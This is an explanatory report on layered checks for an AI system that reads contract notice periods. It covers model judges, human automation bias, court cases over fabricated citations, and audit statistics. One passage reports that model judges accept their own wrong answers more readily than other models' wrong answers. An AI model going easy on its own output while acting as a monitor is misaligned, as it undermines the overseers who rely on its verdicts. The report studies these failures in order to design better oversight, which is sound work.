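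Ambiguous sentences may explain some of this agreement, since a careful judge can reasonably differ from the majority of annotators on them. But they don't explain most of it, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. The judges are also older models, and they voted in parallel instead of acting as gates in a chain.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) shows how the same overlap weakens a chain of checks. Singh and Pawar inserted 346 numerical errors into extracts from company filings and had several models look for suspicious figures without access to the filings. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 95 of the errors and Qwen3.5 missed 45. If the misses were independent, the two models would have had about 12 in common, but they had 30. Qwen3.5 missed 13% of all the errors but 32% of those that Gemini missed. Wrong dollar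 amounts were generally harder to detect than wrong percentages, because a company's costs can be off by 13% and still look plausible to a model that can't check the filing.

Combining two checks that used different evidence worked far better. GPT-4o, which also judged only plausibility, missed 28.0% of the errors, and a program that compared each figure with reference values missed 8.1%. Only 2.3% of the errors got past both checks, which matches the product of the two rates, as expected if the misses were independent. That is only eight errors, so the match is partly luck, but the two checks do fail for largely unrelated reasons. The program fails when a number appears in an unexpected format, and the model fails when a wrong number is plausible.

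### Checking a fact before it changes form

The two checks soon stopped being independent. Singh and Pawar's main experiment used four AI agents in sequence, each of which saw only the previous agent's text. The first extracted figures from the filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote a report, and the fourth reviewed it for consistency. The researchers inserted the errors after the first step, shifting amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

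The paper uses Boeing's cost of goods sold as an example. The true figure is $63.1 billion, but the extract gives $71.2 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, the writer attributes the rise to supply chain problems, and the reviewer approves the report as well structured. A checker at that stage has to correct the calculation and question the supply chain explanation, as well as compare the original figure with its source.

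| Text checked, by agent | GPT-4o caught | Matching program caught | Both missed | Both would miss if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 72.0% | 91.9% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Analysis | 60.4% | 73.1% | 15.6% | 10.7% |
| Writing | 53.2% | 65.0% | 23.7% | 16.4% |
| Review | 50.9% | 67.1% | 23.7% | 16.2% |

Most of the damage happened when the second agent turned raw figures into calculations. The table probably exaggerates the harm, because agents also drop figures as they rewrite. In a later run with a different model and no checks, 60.7% of the wrong numbers were still in the final report. Some of the rest had disappeared, and some may have survived inside a ratio or a conclusion.

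That later run was part of a comparison between three arrangements, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| | No checks | Check at the end | Check at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of inserted errors | 26 of 140 | 28 of 140 | 96 of 140 |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. But their comparison doesn't isolate timing, because the end check could only detect errors and nobody corrected the report afterwards. Its 2.3-point improvement over no checks is therefore probably due to chance. The matching program in the main experiment still caught 67.1% of the errors at the last stage, so an end check that could withhold reports would have done much better than 58.4%, but it would also have withheld most of them. If a check catches an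 error at the first handoff, the system can repair one number instead of withholding the whole report.

The gates at the handoffs lowered the quality of the reports, but the scores make it hard to tell by how much. The model that scored the reports judged internal consistency without access to the true figures, so it could rate a smooth report with a false number above an accurate one with a gap. Reports also scored 0.28 higher with an end check that changes nothing than with no checks, which suggests that scores vary by at least that much between runs. In 87 of the 266 cases where a gate flagged an error, the next agent removed the wrong value but failed to insert the right one, which left a gap in the text. Only one of the 266 flags was mistaken, so false alarms don't explain the gaps.

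The three gates also overlapped heavily in the errors they caught, because they all ran the same matching program against the same reference values. Separately, they caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors. Singh and Pawar multiply the three miss rates to predict that 10.6% would get past all three, but 23.1% did. (Fewer remained in the final report, because rewriting removed some.) The first gate missed about 85 errors, and the other two together caught only about five of them.

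The 16.2% is better than most operators should expect. The gates had access to reference values, including the original figures before the researchers changed them, and a real system has no such values to check against. The errors were also fairly large, and smaller ones could fall within the program's 2% tolerance. The experiment covered one subject and one straight chain of agents. It didn't test the simpler remedy of passing figures between agents in labelled fields with their sources attached, so that they don't get lost in prose.

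### Placing the contract system's checks

The contract system already uses labelled fields, so checking values before calculating with them takes little extra work. For the Norwell contract, it should check the 120-day notice period against the amendment and the end of the term against the schedule before code subtracts the notice period from the end date. If the first check runs on an email that gives only the deadline of 1 December 2026, the checker has to work out which notice period the system used. The system should keep the quotation attached to each value at every step. It is also worth checking a date just before the system saves it in a shared calendar, because every later reminder will repeat any mistake.

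Between two such steps, the order of the gates matters much less. If the answer doesn't change and no gate receives another's verdict, an answer that would fail at least one gate gets rejected whatever the order. The cheapest gates should therefore go first, so that the firm doesn't pay for a model to judge an answer whose quoted clause doesn't exist.

What evidence the checks use matters more than how many checks there are. The table covers a case in which Norwell's amendment was never filed and the system answers from the 90-day clause.

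| Check | Evidence it uses | Can it expose the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Text match | The contract in the register | No |
| Recalculation | The extracted values | No |
| Second judge, from another developer | The same clause | No |
| Comparison with recent letters from Norwell | The firm's correspondence | Yes, if a letter mentions the new notice period |
| Comparison with the legal department's list of signed amendments | Records kept outside the register | Yes, if the list is complete |

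A different model is still useful for catching reading errors, since Qwen3.5 caught 65 of the 95 errors that Gemini missed. But for an outdated clause, giving the same model a different document helps more than having another model read the same document.

Before paying for a new check, the firm should test it on errors that the existing checks missed. A fourth check might catch 70% of all recorded wrong answers but only 2 of the 20 that the first three missed. In that case, the firm would do better to find out what the other 18 have in common.

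## What human reviewers catch and miss

A human reviewer may have evidence that the contract system's automated checks can't use. An employee who remembers agreeing to a longer notice period with Norwell may question an answer of 90 days, even if every document in the register supports it. But people also approve wrong answers that they could have caught, particularly when the answers are fluent and errors are rare. How many errors they find depends largely on what they do with each answer, which an instruction to "review" it doesn't specify.

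### Three tasks called review

A reviewer may just read an answer and judge whether it sounds right. A more careful reviewer opens the cited source and compares it with each claim. The most thorough reviewer finds the answer in the documents without looking at the model's. The times in the table are rough assumptions for the contract system.

| Task | Time per answer | Time for 10,000 answers | An error it can expose | An error it misses |
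|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading for plausibility | 20 seconds | 56 hours | A notice deadline that falls after the contract ends | 90 days instead of 120 |
| Checking claims against the source | 5 minutes | 833 hours | A value that differs from the quoted clause | An exception in a schedule that the answer doesn't mention |
| Redoing the work | 30 minutes | 5,000 hours | The missing exception | An amendment that nobody filed |

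If a full-time employee works about 150 hours a month, checking every answer against its source would take five or six people, and redoing all the work would take 33. A single employee who reviews all 10,000 answers has less than a minute for each and can do little more than judge whether it seems plausible.

Plausibility is a weak test of a language model's output, because the wrong values usually look reasonable. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked drafts against company financial statements and could look up one line at a time. With no lookups, it caught none of the drafts that contained a planted error. It caught 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Its single lookup landed on the misreported line about twice as often as a random choice would have, so reading the draft helped it decide where to look.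 This isn't direct evidence about people, and there were only 25 defective drafts for each number of lookups.

In the experiment, each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error wasted 10 hours, so nine lookups were worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts (27/600) were wrong. The contract firm can do the same calculation. If 0.5% of answers are wrong and a source check takes 5 minutes, checking every answer is worthwhile only if a missed error wastes more than about 17 hours of work, or 33 hours if reviewers catch only half the errors. The loss from a missed cancellation deadline on a large contract would easily exceed that, but the loss from a wrong date in a small one might not.

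### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Liu and Gao summarise research that separates two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for instance by entering the wrong renewal date in a calendar. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

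Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, describes Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of studies in aviation, medicine and the military. They explained automation bias as a problem of attention, and found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to think about. Okumura adds that language models' fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible than that of older systems.

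Deferring to the machine is often sensible, which makes the bias hard to train away. Suppose the contract system is right 99.5% of the time and an employee reading the same contract alone is right 97% of the time. If their errors are independent, then when only one of them is right, it is the system about six times out of seven. An employee who always overruled the system would introduce more errors than they corrected. Review helps when the employee treats a disagreement as a reason to look at the contract again.

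Trials with doctors show that a person may add little to a strong model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 50 physicians in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who used conventional resources. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two later trials in which physicians did better with a model than without one, but didn't necessarily beat the model working alone.

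The opposite failure is disuse, in which people start ignoring a tool, often because of its false alarms. An employee who has opened dozens of flagged contract answers and found nothing wrong may start approving them without reading them.

### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers measure how often reviewers miss errors by planting known mistakes in a model's output and recording how professionals respond to it. Most of these experiments involve doctors.

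In the study closest to ordinary office work, physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. On average, they missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts, according to *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the PcMED Project's summary of the 2025 study by Biro and colleagues. Most physicians who received a draft with an error didn't correct it.

Experts who checked AI ratings of teaching videos in *EduPanel* (2026) did slightly better, catching 44% of the planted errors and wrongly disagreeing with 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. At the same overall rates, the contract firm's reviewers would catch about 18 errors and question 996 correct answers if 40 of the 10,000 answers were wrong. Dates are less a matter of opinion than teaching quality,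 so the false-alarm rate should be much lower for contracts.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether training protects people from errors in AI output. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received a set with deliberate errors in three cases.

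Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Only three of the six cases had errors, so if the whole loss came from those, accuracy on them was about 28 points lower. The physicians didn't have to consult the model, so the result isn't due to an instruction to follow it. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't establish whether the flawed advice made physicians less accurate than they would have been on their own.

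Review can also work very well. *For the record*, a review of research on software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians can check the draft against what they remember saying to the patient. Speech recognition also tends to produce words that look out of place, whereas a language model's mistakes usually fit the sentence.

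Evidence from real clinics is less alarming than the experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined whether physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the trial included no planted errors, so it can't show how many the physicians would have caught.

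### Citations that make a wrong answer convincing

Every answer in the contract system carries a quotation, which should make checking easier. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, show that a citation can also lead a reviewer to accept a wrong answer. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering a question, the physician saw the model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could then change their own answer.

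Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 decisions, 110 went from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. The sources were also useful evidence of whether the model's answer was right. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought at least one source supported the answer, it was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they found no such support.

The danger was in the remaining cases. The table shows what physicians did when they disagreed with the model and either they or the model was right.

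| Physician's view of the sources | Wrong physicians who adopted the model's right answer | Right physicians who kept their answer when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the model | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the model | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a source seemed to support a wrong answer from the model, physicians who had been right gave up their own answer in 15 of 23 cases. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign supportive sources at random, so the questions with misleading sources may also have been the ones on which physicians felt least certain. The model, Llama-4 Scout, is also far weaker than current ones, though a stronger model that errs less often may be more persuasive when it is wrong.

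In the contract system, the equivalent is an answer that states a 60-day notice period and quotes the early-termination clause word for word. A reviewer who compares the number with the quotation will find that they match, but also has to check that the clause is about renewal.

### Expertise, warnings and time pressure

Experience helps, but even very experienced people follow wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

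| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a test without wrong suggestions would have missed most of the benefit of experience. A smaller study of radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that more training was strongly protective, but it involved only about 20 people. For contracts, the relevant expertise is probably knowing how renewal clauses work, and familiarity with AI may matter less.

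Warnings about particular answers seem to help more than general training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. Three models from different families supplied the ratings. That group scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial doesn't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The traffic light also relies on model judges, so if they misread a clause, a green light will make the reviewer less likely to notice the error.

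*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined how AI support and time pressure affected pathologists' estimates of the percentage of tumour cells in a sample. In 560 assessments with AI support, the pathologists changed their minds 67 times about whether the percentage was above or below 25%. Of those changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right judgment with a wrong one. The harmful changes made up about 7% of all assessments with or without time pressure, but under pressure the resulting estimates were further from the truth. The paper relies on descriptive statistics for these results because its sample was small, so it could have missed a moderate effect of time pressure on how often harmful changes happened.

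### Rare errors

Errors are also rarer in real review work than in most experiments, which makes them harder to catch. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a find.

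If 0.4% of the contract answers are wrong, an employee who checks 50 a day will see an error about once a week. The 30% figure is for searching images, so it doesn't apply directly to comparing a date with a clause. But reviewers could easily develop the same habits, and good automated checks make this more likely by removing the errors that would have kept them alert.

This is also a reason to treat the experimental catch rates with caution. In the Pakistani trial, half the cases with altered advice contained errors, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than an employee at the contract firm would. But participants in an experiment don't face the consequences of approving a wrong answer.

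### What court records show

Court filings are useful evidence because lawyers have a professional duty to check them. The best-known list of failures is the database of Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. According to the software vendor Vaquill, it contained 2,184 cases as of 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) counts 100 in the UK, including suspected cases.

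Sources disagree on whether fabricated citations in court filings are becoming more common. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) identifies over 1,000 filings with fabricated citations and reports that the number grows every year. But *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports Charlotin's finding that cases worldwide have fallen this year, which he attributes to greater awareness and better models. A cumulative database can keep growing while new cases become less frequent, and courts may rule on a filing long after a lawyer submits it.

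Neither count gives a catch rate, which would require knowing how many drafts contained invented material before review. A lawyer who deletes a fake case from a draft leaves no public record. Many errors that get past the lawyer are also missing, because Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material.

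If courts have identified one in ten faulty filings, reviewers missed about 21,840. The database would then be compatible with reviewers having caught 27% of faulty drafts, if there were 30,000 to begin with, or 99%, if there were two million.

Individual cases are more informative because judges explain how a check failed. In *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, which a California appeals court decided in July 2026, a lawyer had used generative AI to add quotations to a brief during breaks in another trial. According to extracts Eugene Volokh published in *Reason*, the lawyer asked his paralegal to verify the quotations. She had verified an earlier draft and, after a short exchange, believed he had already checked the additions. The brief reached the court with fictitious quotations.

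The court held that the plan would have been inadequate even without the misunderstanding. A paralegal can confirm that a decision contains certain words, but the court wanted someone qualified to judge whether the decision supports the argument. California's State Bar guidance requires a lawyer to review all AI output for accuracy, including the analysis. Lawyers must also read the authorities they cite. The lawyer had to pay $1,500.

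Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that three lawyers in a federal case in Delaware broke professional rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities. The local counsel took responsibility for the brief's errors, though he said he had received it at the last minute. The magistrate judge imposed sanctions of $3,000 on the other two lawyers only.

Even a warning doesn't guarantee a proper check. Masnick (2026), in *ai hallucinations*, describes how lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation were caught citing fake cases, then filed a corrected brief that contained more of them. The corrected brief in *Leiske* still misdescribed its sources.

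Courts have responded by requiring people to confirm that they checked their sources and quotations. On 20 November 2026, the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit published a rule on filings that use AI. Henderson reports that lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations. If they don't comply, the court can treat the affected issue as waived, strike the document, decide the appeal against them or impose financial penalties. The Tenth Circuit's *FRAP and Local Rules* page lists 1 January 2027 as the effective date of its new local rules.

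The version the court proposed in September went beyond matching words by requiring a person to confirm that each source exists, that quotations are accurate, and that the citations and legal analysis are reliable, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026). Connecticut's state judges similarly require filers to independently verify citations, legal authorities and evidence that AI tools produce, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

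### The dispute over mandatory oversight

Some critics of such rules consider them unnecessary. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, dropped a similar proposal in 2024 after lawyers argued that existing duties were enough. Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* reports that several law scholars supported that decision, and that Judge Fuentes withdrew his order on AI because he found it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome.

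Mandatory review can also shift blame without reducing errors. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies and concluded that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Green argues that the policies then make faulty systems look acceptable. He proposes requiring agencies to show that oversight works before relying on it.

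Defenders of human review reply that people have knowledge that the system lacks. In *Del Biaggio*, the lawyer had such knowledge but didn't use it. One of the invented quotations supposedly came from the California Supreme Court 26 years earlier and stated exactly what he wanted to argue. The court thought this should have made him suspicious, because he hadn't found it when he researched the same issue for the trial. An automated check would have had no record of that earlier search.

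They also argue that someone has to answer for the result. A court can fine a lawyer, who then has a reason to check the next brief, but it can't fine a model. That is a good argument for naming a responsible person, but it doesn't show that the person will find the errors. In the Delaware filing, the responsible person didn't. Critics and defenders could both accept a requirement that the responsible person have the sources, time and authority needed to check the result.

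Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in public places, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

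Under the Act's original timetable, Article 14 would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for most of these systems, and to August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products, so operators should check which timetable is now in force. The Act's high-risk categories include hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. A system that reads notice periods in supplier contracts would probably fall outside Article 14, but the firm can still use the article as a checklist.

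### Designing the reviewer's job

The contract firm should start by putting the source next to the claim. In the research that Liu and Gao summarise, explanations often increased over-reliance, but reduced it when checking the output was easy compared with doing the task alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to a model when its output is harder to verify. The screen should therefore open the contract at the cited clause and show all of it, including the heading, rather than only the words the model quoted. A reviewer who saw the heading "Early termination" could tell that the 60-day answer was wrong.

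This arrangement does little to help the reviewer catch omissions, because the reviewer sees only the passages the model relied on. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a tool that flags missing facts as well as unsupported claims. The contract system could list every other clause and schedule that mentions renewal or notice, so the reviewer knows where else to look.

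Reviewers can also commit to their own answer before they see the model's. Liu and Gao cite evidence that this reduces over-reliance, but it doesn't eliminate it. The dermatologists answered first and still abandoned correct answers when a source seemed to contradict them. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial that compared consulting the model before and after forming an opinion, and both orders improved diagnosis over conventional resources. For a high-value contract, the software could show the clause, ask the reviewer to type the notice period, and only then reveal the model's value. If the two differed, the reviewer would check both against the text.

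Workload is harder to set because the research doesn't give a safe number of answers per hour. Studies of attention and time pressure do suggest that rushed reviewers perform worse, and the lawyer in *Del Biaggio* blamed his limited time. Managers may also allow too little time for review because they expect AI drafting to save time. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per reply, which even a brief check of a patient's record could use up. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note, according to *For the record*.

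One full-time employee at the contract firm can check 1,800 answers a month against their sources, at five minutes each. That is enough to cover all the answers that the automated checks flag and those about the most valuable contracts. Checking these properly is better than glancing at all 10,000.

A reviewer who finds a problem also needs the authority to stop the answer. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. In *EduPanel*, experts disagreed much more with planted errors than with correct ratings, but they revised their own ratings almost equally often, 21% of the time for planted errors and 17% for correct ratings. Noticing an error therefore doesn't always lead to action. The local counsel in Delaware had formal responsibility but received the brief too late to do much with it. In the contract system, a reviewer's rejection should block the answer immediately, without a manager's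 approval, and speed targets shouldn't penalise the reviewer for rejecting it.

When an error would have serious consequences, a second person should review the answer. Suppose each reviewer misses 56% of errors, as the experts in *EduPanel* did. Both would miss 31% of errors if their misses were independent, and 39% if their misses had a correlation of 0.3. The gain disappears if each assumes that the other has done the work, as the lawyer and paralegal did in *Del Biaggio*. Each reviewer should record an answer without seeing the other's, and at least one should start from different evidence, such as the legal department's list of signed amendments.

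## Measuring the errors that remain and deciding whether to release

How much review the contract firm needs depends on how many wrong answers get past its other checks. The firm can't calculate that number from each layer's separate catch rate, because the layers tend to miss the same errors. An example with invented rates shows which figures the firm has to measure.

### From 400 errors to 60

Suppose 400 of the month's 10,000 answers are wrong. A text check looks for the quotation in the contract and the value in the quotation. It catches half of the wrong answers and rejects 1% of the right ones. A model judge then reads the rest. On its own it catches 70% of wrong answers, but it catches only 40% of those that pass the text check, and it rejects 3% of the right ones. Finally, a reviewer reads every remaining answer, catches half of the errors and rejects no right answers.

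| Stage | Wrong answers left | Right answers left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 400 | 9,600 | 4.0% |
| After the text check | 200 | 9,504 | 2.1% |
| After the model judge | 120 | 9,219 | 1.3% |
| After the reviewer | 60 | 9,219 | 0.65% |

The judge's two catch rates are consistent. Given all 400 errors, it would catch 280: the 200 that the text check also catches and 80 others. Only those 80 reduce the errors left after the text check. If the firm had applied the 70% rate to those remaining errors, it would have expected 60 errors after the judge and 30 after the reviewer, about half the real numbers.

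The two automated checks flag 661 answers, of which 280 are wrong and 381 are right. Checking the flagged answers against the contract, at five minutes each, takes 55 hours, or about 12 minutes per error found. Checking the other 9,339 at the same rate takes 778 hours and finds 60 errors, or about 13 hours per error.

Careless handling of the flagged answers could undo much of this work. If an employee approved half of the 280 wrong ones and all the right ones, the firm would release 200 wrong answers among 9,800, or 2.0%, which is worse than the 1.3% before the reviewer started. A flag should make people more careful, but it is safer to look up each flagged answer in the contract without relying on the model's version. This takes about 330 hours at 30 minutes per answer.

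### Testing on the system's own errors

To measure the starting error rate, the firm draws a random sample of answers that have not yet been checked and has someone who knows the contracts work out the correct answer to each question. Staff complaints cannot replace this sample because they cover only the errors that someone noticed.

A sample of 1,000 answers would contain about 40 wrong ones. When the firm runs its checks on these, it might find that 20 pass the text check and that the judge catches 8 of those 20. This gives the 40% in the example, but with only 20 errors the true rate could be anywhere from 19% to 64%, which would leave between 72 and 162 errors after the judge instead of 120. The firm should therefore combine several months of errors before relying on this figure. The sample also contains about 960 right answers, enough to estimate the false-alarm rates much more precisely.

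These errors have to come from the firm's own model, as Han stressed, because a judge may be much better at catching other models' mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models assess wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. A judge that accepts 30% of other models' errors would accept 50% of its own at the low end of that range and 79% at the high end.

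### Planting known errors

Real errors take a long time to collect when they are rare, so the firm may also want to plant some. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) shows how to do this without rewarding a judge that flags everything. The study started with 193 correct records of tasks in a test system for patient records. Ghafouri made 416 altered copies, each with one error, such as a skipped laboratory test or a dose ten times too high. Six judge models assessed the copies and the originals. Each model's score was the share of faulty copies it flagged minus the share of originals it flagged.

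Judges that saw only the final answer flagged 56% of the correct originals. They scored about zero on errors that left the final answer unchanged, although their catch rate alone would have made them look useful. Ghafouri also included 60 harmless edits, such as reordered fields, to test whether judges reacted to any change. The contract firm could similarly take a correct Norwell answer, replace the 120 days with the 90 days from the old clause, and give the judge both versions.

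Together, the judges and a rule-based checker caught 97% of Ghafouri's planted errors. But the checker's rules covered much the same mistakes Ghafouri had planted, including wrong patients, wrong doses and skipped tests, so it would probably do worse on errors nobody had anticipated.

Planted errors can also be easier to find because they clash with the surrounding text, whereas a model's own errors usually fit. In *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in long image captions by having one model insert errors and another remove any it could detect without seeing the image. Even so, Gemini 3 Pro found 66% of the wrong words in inserted errors but only 10% of those in real errors, and GPT-5.4 found 61% and 9%. Claude Opus 4.6 found 7% of both, so the gap isn't universal. It may also be smaller for contracts than for images.

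The Qwen model that Lin and colleagues tuned on planted errors is a counterexample. It caught all 20 real errors in the 1,161 reviews it checked, but with so few errors to test it on, it could still miss up to 14% of such errors. Planted errors are most useful for finding weak checks, such as a judge or reviewer that misses many of them. A high score on planted errors doesn't establish the catch rate on real ones. The firm also has to remove every planted error before anyone acts on it.

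### Auditing released answers

The residual error rate is best measured directly, by drawing a random sample of released answers and comparing each with the contract. Suppose the audit finds no errors. If the true error rate is r, the chance that n answers contain none is:

(1 − r)ⁿ

If 1% of answers contain an error, an audit of 300 answers has a 4.9% chance of finding none. A clean audit of 300 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 1%. For a clean audit of n answers, the upper limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a firm needs about 3,000 audited answers without an error.

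The example system makes 60 errors a month, but it would still pass an audit of 300 answers without an error about 14% of the time. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for side effects in different age groups. If 30 of the 300 audited answers concern Norwell and all 30 are right, the error rate for Norwell could still be as high as 10%.

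*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly investigators looked for harm whenever a drug trial reports none. An audit that finds no errors raises the same question. If the auditor notices only half of the errors, a clean audit of 300 answers shows only that the error rate is below 2%. The auditor therefore has to work more carefully than the reviewer whose missed errors the audit is meant to find. At 30 minutes an answer, 300 answers take one person 150 hours, or a month, and 3,000 take ten months. The firm can spread the larger audit over ten months only if the system doesn't change during that time.

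If an audit finds errors, the firm should report a range. For example, 19 errors in 3,000 answers give a rate of 0.63%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4% to 1.0%. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* describes a Swedish hospital study designed to review 2,000 records in order to measure a rate of about 5% to within one percentage point. That margin would be too wide to be useful to a firm whose error rate is below 1%.

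### Letting a model do the audit

A model judge could audit every answer, but its count of errors would include false alarms and leave out the errors it missed. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for both with a formula from medical screening. If the judge flags a share F of the answers, its catch rate is c and its false-alarm rate is f, the estimated share of wrong answers is:

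(F − f) / (c − f)

People have to label a separate set of answers first so that the firm can estimate c and f.

Suppose a new judge, with a catch rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 3%, audits the 9,279 answers released in the example. It flags 3.4% of them, and the formula correctly converts this to an error rate of 0.65%. But if the firm had estimated the false-alarm rate at 2.5%, the formula would give 1.4%, and at 3.5% it would give a negative number. To estimate the false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point, people would have to label about 4,500 right answers, more than in the 3,000-answer audit.

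The correction works better when errors are common. In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labelled answers were enough to narrow the range to less than ten percentage points. A range that wide might help the firm compare two early prototypes, but not decide whether 0.65% is acceptable.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

Two reviewers who work separately can provide a rough estimate of how many errors both of them missed. Suppose that in the same batch of answers one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 20 of the second's 30 errors, or two thirds. If that reviewer also found two thirds of all the errors, there are 60 in total:

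40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the reviewers found 50 different errors, so about 10 remain. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. In *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) simulated 48,000 software inspections by pairs of reviewers. They recommend Chapman's version of the estimate, which corrects for small samples and gives a total of 59.5 errors here.

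The basic formula assumes that every error is equally easy to find and that the reviewers' misses are independent. Suppose instead that there are 100 errors, 40 easy and 60 hard. The first reviewer finds 32 easy and 8 hard ones, and the second finds 24 easy and 6 hard ones. If their misses are independent within each group, they should have about 19 easy errors and 1 hard one in common. The first reviewer has again found 40 errors, the second 30, and both 20, but 50 errors remain instead of the 10 that the formula gives.

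The overlap is misleading because it consists almost entirely of easy errors. An error that neither reviewer could find, such as one caused by an unfiled amendment, doesn't affect the estimate. Padberg, in *Empirical Interval Estimates for the Defect Content After an Inspection*, reports that these methods also tend to underestimate the number of defects in software inspections, and are sometimes wildly wrong. Padberg considers overestimates safer because reinspecting a good document is better than passing a bad one.

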